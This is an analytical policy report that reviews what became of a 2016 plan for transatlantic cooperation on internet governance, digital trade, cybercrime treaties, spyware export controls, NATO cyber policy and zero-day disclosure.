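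The OECD text is also a poor substitute for the international instrument on intelligence agencies that Ülgen wanted. It is not binding, Russia and China have not joined it, and it covers data that governments obtain from companies but not data that agencies intercept themselves. The UN's special rapporteur on privacy, Joseph Cannataci, circulated a draft legal instrument on surveillance in 2018, but governments did not take it up.

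One of Ülgen's reasons for optimism about a code, the 2014 EU ruling against mandatory data retention, has also weakened. On 3 September 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the EU's top court, proposed a partial way around the ban. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), Szpunar would let governments require companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data, provided that a "genuinely watertight" technical separation prevents anyone from combining the categories of data into a picture of a person's life. He found that a 2022 Belgian law fails this test. The judges do not have to follow him, but his opinion builds on their recent decisions about online crime.

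### Apple and the promise on backdoors

In February 2016, a month after the report proposed a promise not to demand backdoors, the US government obtained a court order telling Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. The government dropped the case in March, when someone else found a way to unlock the phone, so no higher court decided whether the government could force Apple to help.

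A harder test came from Britain, which would have been a signatory as an EU member when Ülgen wrote but left the EU in 2020. In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to data that customers store in its cloud under Advanced Data Protection. Only the customer holds the encryption keys with this option, so Apple could not comply without redesigning the product. The order reportedly applied to users worldwide. In February Apple withdrew the option from British customers rather than build a backdoor.

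American officials objected strongly. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. But in September the British government reportedly issued a new order, this time limited to British users' data.

The case supports Ülgen's reasoning better than his forecast. One government's order could have exposed people in every other country, so a joint promise would be worth having. Pressure from an ally partly worked, but Washington secured protection only for Americans. If it had been defending a general rule against backdoors, it would have had just as much reason to object to the narrower order, because a weakness that Apple builds for British accounts may also affect others.

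### Digital trade without TiSA

Both electronic commerce measures depended on TiSA, a services agreement that was never completed. After Trump's election, its negotiators cancelled a ministerial meeting planned for December 2016, and they never resumed the talks. They had not agreed on data flows, partly because the EU could not settle its own position in time.

The work moved to the WTO, where a group of members, including the United States, the EU and China, began negotiating rules on electronic commerce in 2019. At first the United States asked for much of what Ülgen had recommended, including free data flows and a ban on data localisation. In October 2023 it withdrew its support for those proposals because Katherine Tai, the US trade representative, worried that trade rules would limit Congress's ability to regulate large technology companies. Ülgen had expected European privacy law to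 be the obstacle and had not considered that the United States might change its position.

The remaining negotiators published a text in July 2024 without any rules on data flows or localisation, though it does ban customs duties on electronic transmissions among its parties. The EU supported the text, but the United States did not. Adding it to the WTO's rulebook requires consensus, and India and others blocked this. The EU has continued to agree rules on localisation without the United States, for instance in a digital trade agreement that it signed with Singapore in May 2025.

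WTO members agreed to a temporary version of the duty ban in 1998, covering electronic transmissions such as downloaded software or films. They renewed this moratorium every couple of years, despite growing complaints from India, Indonesia and South Africa that it costs them revenue as trade moves online. At their 2024 conference in Abu Dhabi, ministers extended it again, until 31 March 2026 at the latest.

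In their joint statement of 21 August 2025, which was mostly about tariffs, the United States and the EU promised not to impose customs duties on electronic transmissions between them and to seek a permanent commitment at the WTO. This was almost the position Ülgen had recommended, with a likelihood score of 3, and they took it despite a trade war. WTO ministers meeting in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 still reportedly failed to agree on extending the moratorium on such duties, with Brazil resisting the long extension that the United States wanted.

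### From joint leadership to European autonomy

In June 2021, President Biden and the EU's leaders created the Trade and Technology Council, which for a few years was something like the standing forum that Ülgen's plan needed. Its ten working groups dealt with subjects from technical standards to the power of online platforms, and ministers met six times, starting in Pittsburgh that September.

The council was useful when both sides already wanted the same thing, as with export controls on Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. But its founders had agreed that each side would keep its freedom to regulate, and they left the dispute over personal data to separate negotiators. The council made no binding rules. Ministers last met in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024, and the second Trump administration did not continue the meetings.

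By then the EU had two new laws for online platforms. The Digital Services Act requires them to deal with illegal content and explain how they moderate content. The Digital Markets Act restricts how the largest platforms treat competitors and customers, and most of the companies it covers are American. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act.

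The August 2025 joint statement included a promise to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", a phrase each side could interpret as it liked. Four days later Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes or rules hurt American companies. In November the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower steel tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules. In December the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million, its first penalty under the Digital Services Act. The State Department responded that month by denying US entry to Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, and to four anti-disinformation and anti-hate campaigners. In January 2026 the Commission opened another investigation into X, over sexualised images that its chatbot Grok had produced.

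Ülgen recognized that Americans and Europeans view speech differently, but he treated the difference mainly as a matter of privacy and the right to be forgotten. He did not expect Washington to call European regulation censorship, a charge that he and most Western officials in 2016 reserved for Russia and China.

European leaders have meanwhile moved towards greater self-reliance. The Atlantic Council's *Digital sovereignty* (2026) describes how digital sovereignty went from an idea in a small policy community to a goal of Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and entered trade policy. The German Marshall Fund's *A Transatlantic Tech Partnership* notes that this debate is largely about dependence on the United States, not China.

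Ülgen, now a senior fellow at Carnegie Europe, has since turned to the same subject. He co-edited a Carnegie collection on how the EU can pursue economic security while defending a rules-based order. In a follow-up interview, *Can the EU Achieve Its Tech Ambitions?* (Csernatoni and Ülgen 2025), he asked his colleague Raluca Csernatoni whether a new commissioner for technology might be "a decisive step toward EU tech sovereignty", whether the EU's law on artificial intelligence would cause lasting friction with Washington, and what a common understanding might look like. His questions show what concerned him more than what he had concluded, but in 2016 he had presented a common understanding as the starting point.

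Csernatoni's answers suggest how much of the old plan might survive. She thought agreeing on shared principles was more realistic than adopting identical laws, but harder under Trump than before. She also warned that autonomy would divide Europeans, because some eastern and Baltic members still want to stay close to American standards for their security. Cutting ties would also hurt European quantum computing projects, which often depend on American hardware. She recommended that the EU build its own capacity while negotiating separate agreements with the United States on research, talent exchanges and regulation.

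## What became of its proposals on internet freedom, governance and security?

Governments have acted on most of the other ten measures, but the biggest new agreement is a UN cybercrime convention that the United States and the EU at first tried to prevent. It began as a Russian proposal. The EU has since signed it, but the United States has not. The proposed trade penalty for economic cyber-espionage has made no progress at the WTO.

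### Free expression

Ülgen wanted the Freedom Online Coalition to expand, and it grew from 29 governments in late 2015 to more than 40, according to TechRadar's *Americans should be concerned*. He did not foresee that the United States, its most powerful member, would leave. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including the coalition, which received formal notice on 10 February. Secretary of State Marco Rubio complained that such bodies were "dominated by progressive ideology and detached from national interests".

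The coalition works mainly through joint statements and diplomacy, so its effect depends on how influential the participating governments are. Komaitis (2026), in *Trump Ends America’s Leadership on Internet Freedom*, describes it as the only alliance explicitly committed to defending human rights and openness online. Ülgen gave its expansion the highest likelihood score, and that assessment held for about a decade.

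The Global Network Initiative gained European companies, as Ülgen had hoped, when Nokia, Orange, Telefónica, Vodafone and three other telecommunications firms joined in 2017.

### Exports of surveillance technology

Since September 2021, an EU regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, has tightened controls on surveillance technology. Exporters need a licence for listed products, and for unlisted ones if a national authority warns them that the buyer may use the technology for internal repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter that discovers such a risk through its own checks must report it to the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. National governments still issue the licences, so one lenient member state can weaken the controls for the whole EU.

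In March 2023, the United States and 24 other governments endorsed a code of conduct on export controls and human rights, the nearest thing to the transatlantic code Ülgen proposed. They promised to consider human rights when reviewing exports of surveillance tools and to share information about risks. The code is voluntary, and the EU did not join as a body. The first endorsers did not include Italy or Greece, where spyware companies have operated, or Israel, home of NSO Group, maker of the phone spyware Pegasus.

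The United States could use its own market to press companies outside the code. In November 2021 it restricted sales of American technology to NSO. In March 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that threatens US security or that foreign governments have abused. The second Trump administration has been more relaxed. In August 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement revived a $2 million contract with the spyware maker Paragon, and in December the Treasury lifted sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa, another vendor. The Paragon contract may well be legal, since Biden's order does not ban all spyware, but it makes the United States a less convincing advocate of restraint.

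### Control of the internet

US government oversight of the domain name system ended on 1 October 2016, when the Commerce Department let its contract with ICANN expire. Four Republican-led states had sued to stop this, but a federal judge ruled against them the day before.

ICANN's new rules gave governments roughly the modest increase in power that Ülgen had recommended, but not control of the organization. The board now needs a 60 percent vote, rather than a simple majority, to reject advice that the governments on its advisory committee agree on. The committee is also one of five groups that can jointly block budgets and remove the board, though it cannot vote when the dispute is about the board following the committee's own advice.

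Russia, one of ICANN's main critics, had long complained that the organization served American interests. In late February 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Ukraine asked ICANN to cut off Russia's internet domains. ICANN refused in early March because it has to stay neutral, and this independence protected Russia.

The Internet Governance Forum's mandate was due to expire in 2025, but that December the UN General Assembly made it a permanent UN forum and asked for proposals to make its funding more secure. The forum had relied on voluntary contributions, so this is close to what Ülgen proposed. It still makes no decisions, which probably helped governments with opposing views agree to keep it.

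### The Budapest Convention

The Budapest Convention had 47 parties in early 2016 and 82 on 2 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Fourteen countries joined between December 2023 and May 2026, all outside Europe and most in Africa or the Pacific. Many of them joined even though the UN was just finishing a rival treaty.

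Ülgen had complained that Greece, Ireland and Sweden were missing from the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. Greece and Sweden have since ratified it, but Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, has not. Mexico, which he described as about to sign, was still on the list of invited states ten years later. Russia, China, India and about a hundred other countries remain outside the convention.

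The existing members have been slow to update the convention. A second protocol, open for signature since 2022, would let police ask companies in other member countries directly for some kinds of data. It needs five ratifications to take effect, and by June 2026 only Costa Rica, Hungary, Japan and Serbia had ratified it. Another 48 states, including the United States, had signed but not ratified it.

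### How a Russian proposal became a UN treaty

In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to negotiate a global cybercrime convention. Russia had sponsored the resolution, and the United States and EU members voted against it. After losing the vote, they joined the negotiations and tried to limit the convention.

They largely succeeded. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* reports that Moscow originally wanted the treaty to include offences such as subversion and "discrediting the authorities", but the final text is about hacking and fraud. Russia is so unhappy with the outcome that it plans to ratify with reservations. The General Assembly adopted the convention without a vote on 24 December 2024, after more than five years of work, according to the United Nations' *UN General Assembly adopts landmark convention on cybercrime* (2024).

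The convention requires each party to do three main things:

- make a set of acts criminal, including breaking into computers, intercepting data, online fraud, grooming children and sharing intimate images without consent
- give its police powers to preserve, search and seize electronic data
- help other parties obtain electronic evidence, both of these offences and of any "serious crime", which means one with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison

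The third duty explains much of the treaty's appeal. Walker and Oliveira (2024), in *The final call*, found that the wish to collect and share electronic evidence drove the negotiations, and that many countries got the wide scope they wanted. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) documents the need for such evidence, citing the Commission's 2018 findings that at least 85 percent of criminal investigations needed electronic evidence and at least 55 percent involved a cross-border request for evidence.

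### The human rights dispute

It is also the duty that worries human rights groups most. Each country sets its own sentences, so a government that jails its critics for four years can call criticism a serious crime and ask other countries for the critics' messages. Security researchers worry about being prosecuted for hacking, because they often break into systems to find weaknesses. The convention allows countries to limit the hacking offence to people with dishonest or criminal intent, as Azerbaijan has done, but does not require it.

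The Commission replies that the treaty contains more safeguards than any earlier UN agreement on crime. Article 6 rules out any reading that permits suppressing human rights, including freedom of expression. A country can refuse a request if the act is not a crime under its own law, or if it has substantial grounds to believe that the aim is to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. It can also withhold personal data if its own data protection law prohibits sending it. The Commission adds that parties cannot use reservations to escape these safeguards.

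These replies are convincing for data held in Europe, where a ministry or court is likely to refuse an abusive request. They are much less convincing for a dissident's data held in a country that also punishes dissent, because refusal is optional and two such governments would have little reason to refuse each other's requests.

The Budapest Convention is wider than the UN treaty on this point, since its members share electronic evidence of any crime, with no four-year threshold. The main difference is in who takes part, as Russia, Iran and North Korea have all signed the UN treaty.

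Governments disputed the safeguards until the last day. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee to Elaborate a Comprehensive International Convention* (2024) records that an Iranian attempt to delete the Article 6 paragraph on the suppression of rights failed by 23 votes to 102, with 26 abstentions. Russia and India voted to delete the paragraph and China abstained, while Brazil, South Africa and Algeria voted with the United States and the EU to keep it. The Western side had been in the minority at Dubai in 2012. Although the question there was different, the vote on Article 6 is some of the best evidence for Ülgen's belief that a joint transatlantic position can attract wider support.

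### Many signatures, few ratifications

The EU signed the UN Cybercrime Convention in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts 96 signatories by December 2026, including Britain, Canada, Australia and two-thirds of EU members. India, which had stayed out of the Budapest Convention for years, signed on 25 September, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

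The treaty needs 40 ratifications to take effect and has only three, from Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. After the Hanoi ceremony, GI-TOC, a Geneva-based research network on organised crime, expected that reaching 40 "should not take long". Qatar, the first to ratify, declared that it was not bound by the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. The Commission had presented grooming and intimate images as among the treaty's main additions to the Budapest Convention.

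Governments are already arguing about a supplementary protocol. The General Assembly asked them to negotiate it when it adopted the convention, and talks start in January 2027. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe a Chinese proposal to criminalise deliberately spreading false information with AI. Russia's longer list includes extremism, offences involving historical content, and a catch-all for other unlawful acts online that cause substantial harm. Russia could thus recover in the protocol some of what it lost in the convention. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want proof of a gap in existing law before new offences are added.

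In January 2026, governments also failed to agree on rules for civil society groups' participation in meetings of the treaty's members, so the old dispute between intergovernmental and multistakeholder governance continues here too.

### How the treaty compares with Ülgen's proposal

The UN convention has a chapter on technical assistance but deals mainly with criminal law and evidence, whereas Ülgen wanted a narrow instrument on prevention.

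| | Ülgen's proposed instrument | Budapest Convention | UN convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Help countries detect attacks and identify culprits | Common offences and police cooperation | Common offences, police cooperation and wider evidence sharing among UN members |
| Evidence covered | Forensic evidence of cyberattacks | Electronic evidence of any crime | Electronic evidence of treaty offences and other serious crimes |
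| Support in 2026 | Never negotiated | 82 parties, including the United States and all EU members except Ireland | 96 signatories, including the EU but not the United States; 3 ratifications |

Washington has also pulled back from the kind of practical help Ülgen had in mind. Just Security's *U.S. Withdrawal from International Cyber Organizations Weakens Global Cooperation Against Cyber Threats* notes that the January 2026 withdrawal order also covered the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps governments build cyber skills, and a European centre in Helsinki that studies hybrid threats such as disinformation and sabotage.

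### Penalties for economic espionage

The WTO has no penalty for economic cyber-espionage and would struggle to enforce one. Its appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

Ülgen wanted a trade penalty approved by the WTO. The United States instead acted on its own in 2018, imposing tariffs on Chinese goods after an investigation that blamed Beijing for, among other things, hacking into American companies. The tariffs affected Chinese exporters whether or not they had gained from stolen secrets. In September 2020 a WTO panel ruled that the tariffs broke trade rules.

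Sanctions have come closer to Ülgen's idea. A US law of January 2023, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, provides for sanctions on foreigners who knowingly carry out, or benefit from, significant thefts of American trade secrets. This is very close to the penalty Ülgen proposed for beneficiaries, and the US can impose it without anyone else's consent. Its first reported use, in February 2026, was against a Russian company that had bought hacking tools stolen from an American defence contractor. The EU created sanctions for cyberattacks in 2019. Its first list, in July 2020, included two Chinese men and a Chinese company over a campaign that stole commercial data from multinationals.

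### The US-China agreement

The 2015 agreement between the US and China seemed to work at first. In June 2016 the American security firm FireEye reported a sharp fall in break-ins by groups it believed to be Chinese. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and FireEye also credited President Xi's reorganisation of the army and the public exposure of Chinese hackers.

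The US-China agreement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China was breaking its promise. A month later US prosecutors charged two men with working with China's Ministry of State Security to steal business secrets from companies in at least a dozen countries. Ülgen had treated the agreement as a model for others, but it probably shows only that public pressure can stop such theft temporarily.

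The agreement also covered only theft for commercial gain, so China could have carried out two later hacking campaigns without breaking it. In 2024 US agencies warned that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had got into American power, water and transport systems, apparently to prepare for sabotage in a crisis. Another group, Salt Typhoon, spied on people through telephone companies.

### NATO and offensive capabilities

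NATO's leaders recognised cyberspace as a domain of operations in Warsaw in July 2016, as Ülgen had suggested six months earlier. The allies were already discussing the idea, so he may have predicted the decision more than influenced it.

In 2017 and 2018, NATO worked out a way to use offensive cyber capabilities without owning any. A member can volunteer to carry out a cyber operation in support of a NATO mission. The commander asks for an effect, such as disabling an enemy's communications, and the member decides whether and how to provide it. The United States, Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands and Estonia were the first to offer. Members don't have to reveal their methods to each other, which avoids the secrecy problem that had held the alliance back. The arrangement also involves less collective planning than Ülgen wanted when he took NATO's Nuclear Planning Group as a model.

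NATO said in 2021 that a series of smaller cyberattacks might together amount to an armed attack, but it has deliberately not said how many or how severe they would have to be. Ülgen thought adversaries should know the thresholds in advance. It is hard to tell whether NATO's policy deters anyone. In 2022 Iranian hackers disabled government services in Albania, a NATO member. Albania considered invoking the alliance's mutual defence clause but decided against it and expelled Iran's diplomats instead. Deterrence failed in that case, though it may still be working against more destructive attacks.

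### Zero-days

No international instrument restricts zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's maker, and Ülgen thought one unlikely. In November 2017 the White House published the rules by which US agencies decide whether to report a newly found flaw to the maker or keep it for spying. Officials from intelligence, law enforcement and civilian departments weigh each case, starting from the assumption that the flaw should be disclosed. The rules exempt some flaws, including those covered by confidentiality agreements with the sellers, so an agency that buys a flaw may be able to avoid the process. Any president can change the policy, but it follows the recommendation of the review group Ülgen cited.

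In February 2024 Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process, which brings governments and companies together to discuss the market in commercial hacking tools, including spyware and zero-days. A voluntary code of practice followed in April 2025, in which governments promise to use such tools lawfully and to supervise the companies that sell them. Ülgen wanted to make selling zero-days a crime, but the code accepts that hacking tools have legitimate uses and can therefore be traded legitimately.

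EU law has required manufacturers since 11 September 2026 to report any flaw in their products that attackers are already exploiting, with a first warning to the authorities within 24 hours. This shortens the time a zero-day stays usable after someone has exploited it. The law does not oblige intelligence agencies to disclose flaws they find, and security experts worry that a collection of reports about unpatched flaws will attract spies.

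AI is now helping to find more software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. An agency that keeps a flaw secret is relying on nobody else finding it, which becomes less likely as such systems spread.
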